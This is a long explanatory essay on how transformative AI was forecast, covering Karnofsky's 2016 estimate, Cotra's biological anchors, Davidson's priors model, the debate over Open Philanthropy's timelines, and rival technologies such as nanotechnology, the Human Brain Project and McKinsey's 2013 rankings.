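Karnofsky had raised this objection himself. Some supporters of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, argued that its goal justified donating even if the chance of success was tiny. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's mugging, and noted that the institute's own leading figures rejected it too. He had not changed his mind by 2016, when he wrote that being unable to prove that a probability is very low does not justify calling it reasonably high.

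He thought his 10% was different because he had investigated the question and could have reached another answer. He would have lowered his estimate if he had found a longer and more varied list of open problems, more pessimistic advisers, later survey dates, or computers still decades from matching the brain. He also believed he could tell a 10% chance from a 5% one. He gave a chance of 5% or less to meat from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, and the same to a drug working as effectively against many cancers as Gleevec, a very successful leukaemia drug, works against its target.

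This is a good answer for the claim that transformative AI might arrive, but a grant to make AI safer depends on two more things. The AI must be going to cause a catastrophe without the extra work, and the work must prevent it. In the companion essay, Karnofsky thought a global catastrophe caused by an AI accident was not highly likely overall, because people would take precautions. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 5% if transformative AI arrives, and the funded work has a 1% chance of preventing it. Multiplying both by the 10% chance that transformative AI arrives gives 1 in 20,000. That is far higher than the mugger's one in a trillion, but only the 10% had been investigated in the way Karnofsky described. The other two figures are much closer to the guesses that Szabo warned about.

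### Friends, private conversations and "probably not"

The three advisers were close friends of Karnofsky and early in their careers, and he acknowledged that they did not represent the field. They also worked on the technology they were judging. Amodei and Olah later helped found the AI company Anthropic, which Karnofsky has since joined, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* (2025). Their view could still be right, but agreement among three friends who share an outlook is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers.

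Karnofsky worried about being in an "echo chamber", so Open Philanthropy asked 35 researchers to discuss its views and plans, making a particular effort to reach skeptics. It had talked to 25 of them when he wrote, and had met fewer strong skeptics than it expected. The researchers it talked to were generally supportive, but this was weak evidence, because most of them had not spent much time on the risks of advanced AI and a few well-known researchers who seemed likely to be very skeptical had declined to talk.

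Readers could check very little of this because the conversations were confidential and the list of open problems was unpublished. Karnofsky said he did not expect to convince anyone who lacked similar access to experts. To an outsider, the essay was one careful person's report of what a few experts believed, so how much it should have changed a reader's mind depended on how much the reader trusted him.

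Even if Karnofsky's estimate was right, a 10% chance means "probably not". He replied that foundations in particular are well placed to make long-term bets that are unlikely to succeed, and that the research fields they support can take decades to grow, so 20 years is soon by their standards. An investor who needed a return within five years could accept his estimate and still put the money elsewhere.

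### What changed after 2012

Timing had never been Karnofsky's main disagreement with the Singularity Institute. In his 2012 post he argued that nobody could reliably give an all-powerful machine the right goals, and that the institute's theory would probably be irrelevant to the AI people actually built. He also thought advanced AI was more likely to be a tool than an agent, in the way that Google Maps suggests a route but does not drive the car. He listed the doubt about whether AGI was close enough to matter only among his lesser objections, and wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if those had been the only ones.

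A year earlier, Karnofsky had discussed the same questions with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. In their published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades, and Karnofsky answered that this did not sound unreasonable. He considered AGI far off mainly in the sense that many other revolutionary programs would come first, and he compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. Amodei, who joined their phone call, thought it most likely that ideas like "friendly AI" "just won't apply at all to what actually happens".

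Five years before Karnofsky gave his 10% figure, he had found the same number reasonable as someone else's guess about a more demanding target. He nevertheless reports, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, that his view of how soon to expect transformative AI changed significantly during 2015. The two statements are compatible, since finding someone else's guess reasonable is very different from basing an organisation's priorities on it.

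The biggest change Karnofsky describes was in how he interpreted experts' silence. In 2012 he had assumed that any subject so important must have qualified experts, and that they ignored the institute because they had strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know more people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but Stuart Russell agreed with its central worry, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. In August 2015 GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded, still called it only plausible in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* that machines would do many or all human cognitive tasks "some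 time this century".

Deep learning had also undermined one of his assumptions. In 2011 he thought a program could teach itself chess by trial and error because a computer can simulate a chessboard. Learning general intelligence this way, he thought, would require a perfect simulation of the world. He expected people to work out how the brain makes predictions and then program the method into better hardware, which was close to Allen's view that understanding had to come first. Language models instead learned from text, without a simulation of the world or an understanding of how the brain makes predictions.

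### What happened to the hypothesis

The idea that a few general methods might be enough has held up very well. Large networks trained mainly to predict text now translate, write programs, discuss novels and prove theorems, which researchers in 2016 would have treated as separate problems. Karnofsky had singled out unsupervised learning as an obstacle, but it did not cause the slowdown he feared, and logical reasoning improved some years later. His figure of "one to three" breakthroughs is harder to check because there is no agreed definition of a breakthrough. Two obvious candidates are the transformer, a network design from 2017 that most language models use, and training on unlabelled text.

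In the essay, he treated better hardware mainly as something that had made deep learning practical, and expected further progress to come from new ideas and new applications. He did not foresee how much of it would come from making models larger and giving them more data. AI's physical skills also lagged behind, so the hypothesis has held up better for computer work than for manual work.

The forecast is still open. In December 2026, no system could do, without help, most of the jobs people held in 2016, or everything that scientists do in developing a major technology, but 2036 was still ten years away. Even then, the 10% estimate will be hard to judge from the outcome, because an event with a 10% chance probably won't happen, and "at least 10%" is compatible with any higher number. The reasoning behind the forecast is easier to judge. It was better on the question of general methods than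 the reasoning of people who assumed AI would need a separate invention for each skill.

Karnofsky kept to this figure in 2021, when he wrote on his blog Cold Takes that transformative AI had a chance of more than 10% of arriving by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. Other people's expectations changed much faster. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Open Philanthropy had once described its view that AI might transform the world within decades as "very contentious", because so many people thought it too bold. By December 2025 it was also criticised for having expected AGI too late, which Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, called having had "bad AI timelines".

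## How did forecasting models put dates on transformative AI?

Karnofsky's estimate of at least 10% relied on private conversations and an unpublished list, so outsiders could not test it. Open Philanthropy's next forecasts stated their assumptions so that readers could change them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when a developer could afford it. Her colleague Tom Davidson ignored the technology and estimated the chance of success from the decades of failed attempts alone.

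### Six comparisons with nature

These forecasts measure computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. Training a model takes far more FLOP than running it. In his essay *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander notes that GPT-3 runs on a machine perhaps ten times better than an average desktop, but would have taken tens or hundreds of years to train on one.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reached a date in four steps:

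1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.
2. Project how fast better algorithms will lower that number.
3. Project how many FLOP a dollar will buy.
4. Project how much a developer will spend on one training run, and find the year in which that budget is enough.

Cotra counted a model as "transformative" only if it would have made the economy double by about 2024 had it existed in 2020. Since nobody had trained such a model, she drew comparisons from nature, which she called anchors.

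| Anchor | What training resembles | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Requirement halves every | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to peak productivity | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about half a minute | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
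| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | The activity of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

Cotra gave most weight to the three horizon anchors. They assume a model that does 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times her estimate for the brain, and has about 300 trillion parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The horizon is how long a model must act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. Trainers can check a next-word prediction at once, but they might need a year to judge how well a model ran a research project.

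For these anchors, the training computation is F × H × K × P^α. F is the FLOP the model does per second of its own experience, H is the horizon in seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of separate stretches of experience the model needs. Cotra's central values were 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α.

Cotra tried the formula on a smaller goal, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumed 10¹¹ FLOP per second, a horizon of one hour and at least 3 billion parameters. With 3 billion, training would take about 65 billion hour-long stretches, or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have cost some $200 million. She was not surprised that nobody had trained such a model at that price. But if a genome's worth of parameters were enough, it would have cost only a few million dollars, so the lack of such a model was evidence against the genome anchor.

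The term K × P^α is a scaling law, a regular relationship that researchers find by training models of different sizes and measuring the results. With α at 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data. Such laws help forecasters predict the effect of a larger budget, and Sarma and colleagues count them among the inputs with real predictive value. But while forecasters can use a scaling law to predict how many errors a model will make, they cannot use it to work out how few it must make before it can do a scientist's job. Cotra's anchors were an attempt to fill that gap.

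### The lifetime anchor in numbers

A person reaches peak productivity about a billion seconds, or 32 years, after birth. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, about ten times what it took to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra raised the figure to 10²⁷ FLOP because she thought the algorithms of 2020 were less efficient than a child's brain. She then gave the lowest amounts less probability, which raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

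At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a price Cotra called optimistic for 2020, a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would have cost $100 billion. She expected the first $1 billion training run by 2025. If computing prices halve every two and a half years, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If better algorithms have lowered the requirement to 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then, the run needs about nine times more computation than the budget buys. If prices and algorithms keep improving at the same rates and spending doubles every two years, that gap shrinks by a factor of about 2.3 each year and closes late in 2027.

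For the short-horizon anchor, the same assumptions give a date of about 2035. It requires a thousand times as much computation but arrives only eight years later, because budgets grow, prices fall and algorithms improve exponentially. A mistake about these rates can therefore matter more than a large mistake about the anchor. *Projecting compute trends*, by Epoch AI, a group that tracks the growth of AI, left out improvements in algorithms. In its projection, training runs still pass the lowest anchor around August 2030, three of the six by 2050 and all six by 2080.

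Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled that this gave a roughly 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. The chance by 2036 ranged from 2% with conservative assumptions to 45% with aggressive ones, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

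### What years of failure imply

Davidson's semi-informative priors model of 2021 addressed the common complaint that people had been trying to build such machines for decades without success. Karnofsky explains the model in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) with a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation when AI research begins, and learns once a year only how much effort people have put in and whether they have succeeded. What chance should this person give to success in the coming years?

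The simplest version needs one assumption, the chance p that researchers would succeed in their first year. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 1/p). If p is 1/300, the chance is 1 in 300 in the first year, 1 in 301 after one failed year, 1 in 302 after two, and so on.

Davidson counted from 1956, which gives 64 failed years by 2020 and a 1/364 chance of success in the next year. The chance of failing in every year from 2021 to 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379. The chance of success by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or about 4%.

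| First-year chance p | Chance of success within 16 years, as seen in 1956 | Chance of success within 16 years, as seen in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 64% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The years of failure are strong evidence against a forecast as optimistic as Herbert Simon's, but they barely change the view of someone who always expected the work to take centuries. The chance of success by 2036 cannot exceed 20%, whatever the value of p.

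Davidson's own best guess for the chance of AGI by 2036 was 8% rather than 4%, with a range of 1% to 18%. His best guesses for 2060 and 2100 were 13% and 20%. He also measured effort in researchers' time and in computation, both of which were growing fast. If each year after 2020 counts as two earlier years, for example, the next 16 years contain 32 attempts and the chance of success rises from 4% to 8%. Counting effort this way also makes the starting date matter less, because most of the research and computation would be recent or yet to come even if people had been trying to build AGI since the beginning of civilisation.

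Karnofsky treated these figures as a starting point and concluded that his own estimate of more than 10% by 2036 did not need extraordinary evidence. The rule has two weaknesses. It doesn't provide p, so forecasters must choose it by judging how hard such projects usually are. It also treats every year without AGI as an identical failure, so a year in which AI learned to write essays counts the same as a year without progress.

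### Objections from both sides

Many skeptics rejected Cotra's first step because they doubted that more computation would produce intelligence. The date when a larger language model became affordable hardly mattered to someone like Gary Marcus, who thought that larger models would still not understand anything. Within her method, Cotra could represent this doubt only by raising her estimate of the FLOP required or by counting it in the 10% probability she kept in reserve.

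The economist David Roodman reviewed an early draft in April 2020. According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, he mainly criticized how she combined her numbers, using an "ecumenical" approach that mixed several rival hypotheses. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the whole model merely restated the assumption that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing, would continue, because if computing gets cheaper forever, someone can eventually afford enough of it even to repeat evolution.

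Yudkowsky attacked from the other direction in a 2021 essay that called biology-inspired timelines "the trick that never works". His first objection, in Alexander's summary, was that there is no reason an AI should need about as much computation as a brain, just as cars do not contract leg muscles and planes do not flap their wings. His second, which Alexander also found persuasive, was that progress comes from unpredictable new methods as well as gradual improvement. If algorithms had merely become about fifty times more efficient since the years before deep learning, the old methods should match the systems of 2021 when given fifty times the computing power, which Yudkowsky doubted.

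Earlier forecasts based on the brain's computing power had differed. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would come in 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. But Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000 to predict the late 2020s, which looked much more plausible by 2026.

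In the replies to a later post by Yudkowsky, a defender of Cotra's approach called it the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others. He pointed out that comparisons between natural and artificial versions of other things had worked moderately well, but admitted that the written support for this was thin, an eight-page document. This is a fair defence of using the anchors as a rough guide, but it gives little reason to trust any particular date.

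### Which parameters were wrong

Alexander returned to the subject in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026). He relied on a report card on a second model by Davidson, compiled by John Crox from Epoch AI data. Open Philanthropy published that model in January 2023. It built on Cotra's model by adding the effect of AI speeding up its own development, and its median date was 2043.

Cotra and Davidson were close on both spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the building of giant data centres. Cotra's forecasts for these inputs differed substantially from those of the superforecasters described in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Neither Cotra nor Davidson accounted for developers training each AI model for longer, which added further computation.

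Their large mistake was to expect algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when efficiency actually tripled each year. "Effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

The assumed growth rate of effective compute changes the forecast by about a decade. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴. Effective compute would reach that level around 2041 if it grew at a constant 3.6-fold a year, or around 2031 at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's second model, the model's date for AGI moved to 2030.

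Cotra's main evidence on how fast algorithms improve was a study by Hernandez and Brown of programs that recognise images. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match one early program fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with halving times of two to three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow test, but nobody could yet measure progress toward a transformative model.

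Tripling efficiency each year means a halving time of less than eight months, so even the unadjusted figure was too slow, and Cotra's adjustment made the error worse. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more room for improvement, than on easy ones like that image test. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Nostalgebraist noticed this and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn, another reviewer, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster. He also objected that her use of single values for uncertain rates made the forecast look too certain.

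The anchors are harder to judge than the growth rates. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3 onward, it passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ around 2025. Transformative AI did not immediately follow, which is mild evidence against that anchor. At that rate, effective compute had not reached the short-horizon anchor's 10³¹ by the end of 2026.

Alexander nevertheless considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This confuses two kinds of horizon. METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is how long training must wait for feedback. A model can learn from quick feedback and still do long tasks. Cotra had suggested, for example, training a model on short reasoning steps and having it chain them together. Language models have since succeeded at tasks that take people many hours, which suggests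 that the longest horizons were too pessimistic.

Each side of the argument about methods has some support. As of Alexander's retrospective, scaling laws had mostly held and no new paradigm had replaced deep learning, which favours Cotra. The closest thing to a break came around 2024, with models that use extra computation to reason before they answer. But Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded early or because people would find something better in the meantime. His view that Cotra's forecast was too late looks right, even though the new paradigm he expected had not appeared.

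The 2050 date could still be right for transformative AI in Cotra's demanding sense, which had not arrived by December 2026. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post still gave a median of about 2045. But the rates of progress used to produce the 2050 date were too slow, and Sarma and colleagues report that models based on computation now centre on the 2030s.

### The charge against Open Philanthropy

In late 2025 Yudkowsky publicly invited people to refute a charge he had been making in private. He believed two views had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding: that AGI was probably 30 or more years away, and that the chance of AI ruining humanity was 10% or less. He also accused the organization of promoting these views at the expense of saner ones. He compared it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who tells passengers heading for the lifeboats that there is a 10% chance of sinking within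 the week. He would change his mind only if shown that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines and greater fears had controlled substantial money or publicity, and had not merely been allowed to speak.

Yudkowsky was right to treat Cotra's forecast as more than one employee's opinion. When she posted the draft in September 2020, Cotra wrote that its conclusions did not reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" and asked readers not to share its charts widely. But Karnofsky, then the organisation's co-chief executive, called it the forecast he found most informative. A researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that "~30 year median timelines" and a 10% chance of ruin were a fair summary of the organisation's beliefs around 2020.

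The replies were more convincing on whether the forecast had determined how the money was spent. The same researcher thought it had made little difference to grants for technical research, because people prefer to prepare for AI arriving early, when their work has the most influence. He remembered a staff member refusing to tell him the organisation's view in case grantees adapted their own to it. Another commenter pointed to Karnofsky's 2016 essay, which explicitly gave a chance of AI within 20 years as a reason for funding the work. The commenter argued that the grants would have been very different if the organisation had done whatever was best if AI were more than 30 years away.

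Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought that funders who say they mostly expect AI to be far away and not to kill everyone tend to get papers that do more harm than good, partly because researchers know what their funders want to hear. Another participant recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important without concluding that it was dangerous. If this recollection is accurate, some influential people privately considered earlier dates possible than the public forecasts gave.

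An engineer who worked on Davidson's second model, which gave earlier dates, said that the basic model existed by December 2021 and that the report was essentially finished before ChatGPT came out. The engineer was responding to the suspicion that Open Philanthropy had held the model back until ChatGPT made those dates easier to accept.

Karnofsky accepted part of the criticism. He now gave transformative AI a better than even chance by about 2031, and thought his earlier view plausibly counted as "bad AI timelines". But he denied that bad predictions must lead to bad decisions. Between 2016 and 2022, he wrote, he had spent significant time on what to do if AI were ten, five or three years away. He also thought following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, because many of them wanted less work on policy and more money spent quickly.

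Others questioned Yudkowsky's own dates. In 2017 he had bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, and in December 2022 he had suggested that a child conceived then might not live to reach kindergarten. One commenter took these as an implied forecast of 2028 to 2030 and calculated that it would beat Cotra's only if sufficiently powerful AI came before 2037, which he gave a chance of about 55%. Yudkowsky answered that he had mainly said nobody knew, and that admitting this was better than "saying a bunch of wrong stuff".

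The replies were written from memory, many by people with a stake in the answer. They make a good case that Open Philanthropy did not simply fund work as if AI were 30 years away. They answer the complaint about publicity less well, because anyone who wanted to wait could cite a long, respectable report with a median of 2050.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, changed each number in the spreadsheet for Cotra's report to the one he thought most accurate and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as proof that the method was worthless. If the same model could give 2030 or 2050, he argued, people were choosing numbers to fit their intuitions. Kokotajlo replied that intuitions did play a central part, but that working with the model had changed his.

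## Which other technologies were expected to matter as much, and what became of them?

Even a correct date for transformative AI would not have shown that AI deserved more attention than gene editing or solar power. That takes a comparison, and Karnofsky made a short one at the end of his 2016 essay. He listed other developments that could, in principle, transform the world:

- a dramatically better ability to understand and modify the human body and brain
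- extremely cheap, clean energy on a large scale
- radically better manufacturing, such as atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines would build objects by placing individual atoms or molecules
- social science good enough to design institutions that change how people think and live
- global catastrophes, particularly pandemics and worst-case climate change
- dramatic shifts in geopolitics or cultural values

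He did not think most of these were much more likely than transformative AI over the next 20 years. The major exception was pandemics, which Open Philanthropy already worked on. AI seemed different to him because the field had made striking recent progress, there was a plausible account of how a few more breakthroughs could make it transformative, and nobody could name a concrete obstacle that clearly stood in the way.

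The comparison was lopsided because Karnofsky had put a year of work into AI, with advice from researchers in the field, but called his work on the other technologies informal and wrote that he had not investigated many of them to his satisfaction. Someone who spends a year talking to deep-learning researchers will hear how deep learning might succeed, so a year with battery engineers might have produced an equally promising account of cheap energy.

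He was right to single out pandemics. Covid-19 appeared less than four years later, and the World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021. Social science is still nowhere near designing new ways of life. In an experiment that Katherine Milkman and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021, scientists tested 54 four-week programmes to get 61,000 gym members to exercise more. Just under half of the programmes increased exercise while they lasted, but only 8% had a measurable effect afterwards.

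In two test forecasts, Karnofsky gave competitive stem-cell meat and a broad cancer drug as good as Gleevec each a 5% chance or less of arriving by 2036, and both forecasts still look sound. American regulators first let companies sell chicken grown from cells in 2023, but by the end of 2025 hardly anyone could buy it and several states had banned it. The antibody Keytruda treats many kinds of cancer, but it was already on sale in 2016, and in many of those cancers most patients do not respond to it. The forecasts show that Karnofsky was willing to bet against an exciting technology, but neither was about AI's strongest rival, and solar power would have been a harder test.

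### Nanotechnology, a decade after AI

The people most committed to atomically precise manufacturing also expected AI to come first. Since the 1980s, the Foresight Institute had promoted nanotechnology in the original sense of molecular machines that could build almost anything, including more machines. Its blog post *Nanotech and AI*, from about 2009, guessed that "real AI" was about a decade off and real nanotechnology a decade after that.

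Josh Hall's *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, a message to the institute's members from about the same time, gave the same order. Hall thought both fields lacked what he called autogeny, the ability of a technology to help build the next version of itself. A satellite navigation unit would have amazed an AI researcher of the 1960s, but it doesn't help build the next AI device. An iPod can hold ten tons of books, but it doesn't help build a machine that repairs cells. Hall thought both fields had gone wrong when funding moved to applications. AI researchers had started building skills into machines directly, when the goal was to make machines that could learn them.

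Hall's dates for AI were too early, since the loop he was waiting for did not close in the 2010s, but his diagnosis was much better. Deep learning succeeded because its systems learn their skills, and by early 2026 OpenAI credited a model with helping to create itself. In nanotechnology, nobody had yet built a general-purpose machine that assembles other machines atom by atom, although Hall's deadline was still a few years away.

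One likely reason for the difference is that unfinished AI was worth money. Revenue from programs that recognised faces or recommended films paid for more researchers and faster computers, even though those programs were nowhere near general intelligence. A half-working molecular assembler makes nothing anyone can sell. Hall pointed out that biotechnology already had its own kind of autogeny, because living cells reproduce. Most of what people can now build at the molecular scale comes from biology.

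### Peter Thiel and the world of atoms

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, thought the neglected technologies were physical ones. Fortune (2014) reported his view that amazing advances in computing had hidden disappointing progress in energy, transport, biotechnology, disease prevention and space travel. He saw great progress in "the world of bits" and much less in "the world of atoms". His venture capital firm complained that people had wanted flying cars and got 140 characters, then the maximum length of a tweet. Thiel blamed the slow progress in physical technologies for the near stagnation of real incomes since 1973.

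In *Back to the Future*, a lecture at Harvard, Thiel (2015) complained that discussions of technology jumped between short-term worries about smartphones and very long-term nightmares about AI replacing humanity. He said they skipped the next twenty years, the period for which people make concrete plans. Karnofsky's forecast a year later covered that period.

Thiel's main explanation for the stagnation was regulation. In Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that starting a software company might cost $100,000, while getting a drug past American regulators might cost a billion dollars. He said failure in a field then led to more failure, because no sensible parent would encourage a child to study nuclear engineering, for example, and talented people went into software instead. When Cowen asked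 which breakthrough would end the stagnation, Thiel said AI felt "slightly overhyped" and suggested self-driving cars as a more natural candidate.

That was an odd pair of answers, since a self-driving car is mostly an AI problem. Thiel may have been thinking of AGI when he called AI overhyped. In a talk transcribed in *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, he said general AI was unlikely to come any time soon, but that its arrival would be like aliens landing, and the first question would be whether they were friendly. He called it perhaps the one worrying area of technology. He also funded work on AI risk, and a commenter noted that he had been the top donor to Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, throughout its history. *What happened to the future?*, the manifesto of his firm, Founders Fund, argues for backing hard scientific and engineering problems. One of its five areas ran from robots and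 machine learning to true general AI, according to a summary by Trusted Insight (2016).

Self-driving cars, his own pick, did reasonably well. Waymo gave more than 14 million rides in 2025, though in only a few American cities. His firm had invested early in SpaceX, whose rockets became one of the clearest exceptions to the stagnation he described.

*Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) argues that Thiel's idea of progress is too narrow, because small advances often combine into large changes, and that the internet and AI are not trivial. This is fair, but Thiel's complaint was partly about wages, and pointing to impressive software does not answer that. Thiel did not become an AI enthusiast. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that AI was roughly as important as the internet had been in the late 1990s, and The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic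 to AI for a long time’* (2025) takes its title from an interview he gave that December.

### Two billion euros for the brain and graphene

In January 2013, about four months after deep learning's breakthrough on ImageNet, the European Commission chose two research projects to receive up to a billion euros each over ten years. *Flagships of Science*, an article from the EU's research news service CORDIS, describes the six finalists. The winners were the Human Brain Project, which would build computer models of the brain, and a project on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The other finalists included robot companions, electronic personal assistants powered by small amounts of energy from heat or vibration, and a plan to model society with big data. Several of the six projects aimed for what advanced AI might provide, but none was mainly about machine learning.

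The Human Brain Project was the most ambitious attempt to copy the brain, a route that Paul Allen had dismissed. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said that it could simulate a human brain down to its cells within a decade. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a *Nature* feature from 2023, describes what happened. In 2014 the project's leaders cut much of its research on cognition. Eighteen laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a protest letter. In 2015 the board dissolved the three-person committee that ran the project. The project ended in September 2023 without having simulated the brain. It had received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU.

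The project did produce useful science. Its researchers mapped about 200 brain regions in detail, found six that nobody had known about, and modelled a part of the hippocampus with around 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. They also started a trial with 356 patients to test whether a computer model of someone's brain can help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who belonged to the project, was unimpressed by the whole and said, "I see bits of the brain." According to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, a panel that assessed the full ten years for the Commission was strongly positive. EBRAINS, the project's successor, has an interest in that verdict. But both judgments can be right, because the project did a lot for neuroscience while failing at the goal that won it the money.

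Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubted that the project would have got funding at all without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If he was right, a committee that rewards ambitious promises might have chosen an equally unrealistic AI project, which weakens the use of this project as evidence that governments should have funded AI instead. The result supports Allen's claim that brain science advances slowly, although people went on to build capable AI without it. The project received somewhat more than the $500 million Google paid for DeepMind in 2014.

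Graphene has also fallen short of expectations, though less publicly. Manufacturers use it in coatings, composites and parts that carry heat away from electronics, but it has not replaced silicon in computer chips.

### McKinsey's ranking for 2025

*Disruptive Technologies*, published in 2013 by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, estimated a range for how much each of twelve technologies might be worth to the world per year by 2025. The figures include benefits to consumers that GDP leaves out.

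| Technology | Potential value in 2025, in trillions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Mobile internet | 3.7–10.8 |
| Automation of knowledge work | 5.2–6.7 |
| Internet of things | 2.7–6.2 |
| Cloud computing | 1.7–6.2 |
| Advanced robotics | 1.7–4.5 |
| Self-driving and nearly self-driving vehicles | 0.2–1.9 |
| Next-generation genomics | 0.7–1.6 |
| Energy storage | 0.1–0.6 |
| 3D printing | 0.2–0.6 |
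| Advanced materials | 0.2–0.5 |
| Advanced oil and gas exploration | 0.1–0.5 |
| Renewable energy | 0.2–0.3 |

McKinsey ranked the technologies by the upper figure. Ranked by the lower figure, the first is the automation of knowledge work, meaning software that handles office tasks requiring judgment. A mainstream business forecast in 2013 therefore already put something close to today's AI at or near the top. But the forecast treated it as comparable to smartphones and cloud computing, which is a much smaller claim than Karnofsky's.

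McKinsey's estimates for AI in 2025 look far too high. OpenAI, the best-known seller of such software, took in about $13 billion that year, one four-hundredth of McKinsey's lower figure. Customers presumably gain more than they pay, and other companies sell AI too, but the gap is very wide. Software that could do much of this work arrived only around 2025.

Renewable energy came last in McKinsey's ranking, even though McKinsey thought solar and wind might supply as much as 16% of the world's electricity by 2025, up from 2%. The share had already reached about 15% in 2024, according to the energy think tank Ember. Renewables ranked low mostly because McKinsey was measuring economic value. A solar panel usually replaces electricity that people could have got some other way, so solar power adds little economic value even when it spreads very fast.

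Fortune (2015) reported that three McKinsey directors thought the price of lithium-ion battery packs might fall by a third in ten years. The price instead fell by more than two thirds, to an average of $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, according to the research firm BloombergNEF.

Lists like this remain common. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* covers ten key technologies and gives AI a slightly shorter chapter than biotechnology or energy.

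### The optimists of 2020

Late in 2020, several writers argued that the stagnation Thiel had complained about might be ending, and they did not expect AI to be the main reason. In *Techno-optimism for the 2020s*, a post on his economics blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith called green energy and storage the biggest technological revolution of the coming decade. He discussed AI alongside vaccines, lab-grown meat, gene editing and a new space race, and said algorithms might even be able to write op-eds. In the Progressive Policy Institute's *Cracks in the Great Stagnation* (2020), Caleb Watney pointed out that over ten years the price of solar power had fallen by 90%, wind power by 70% and batteries by 87%.

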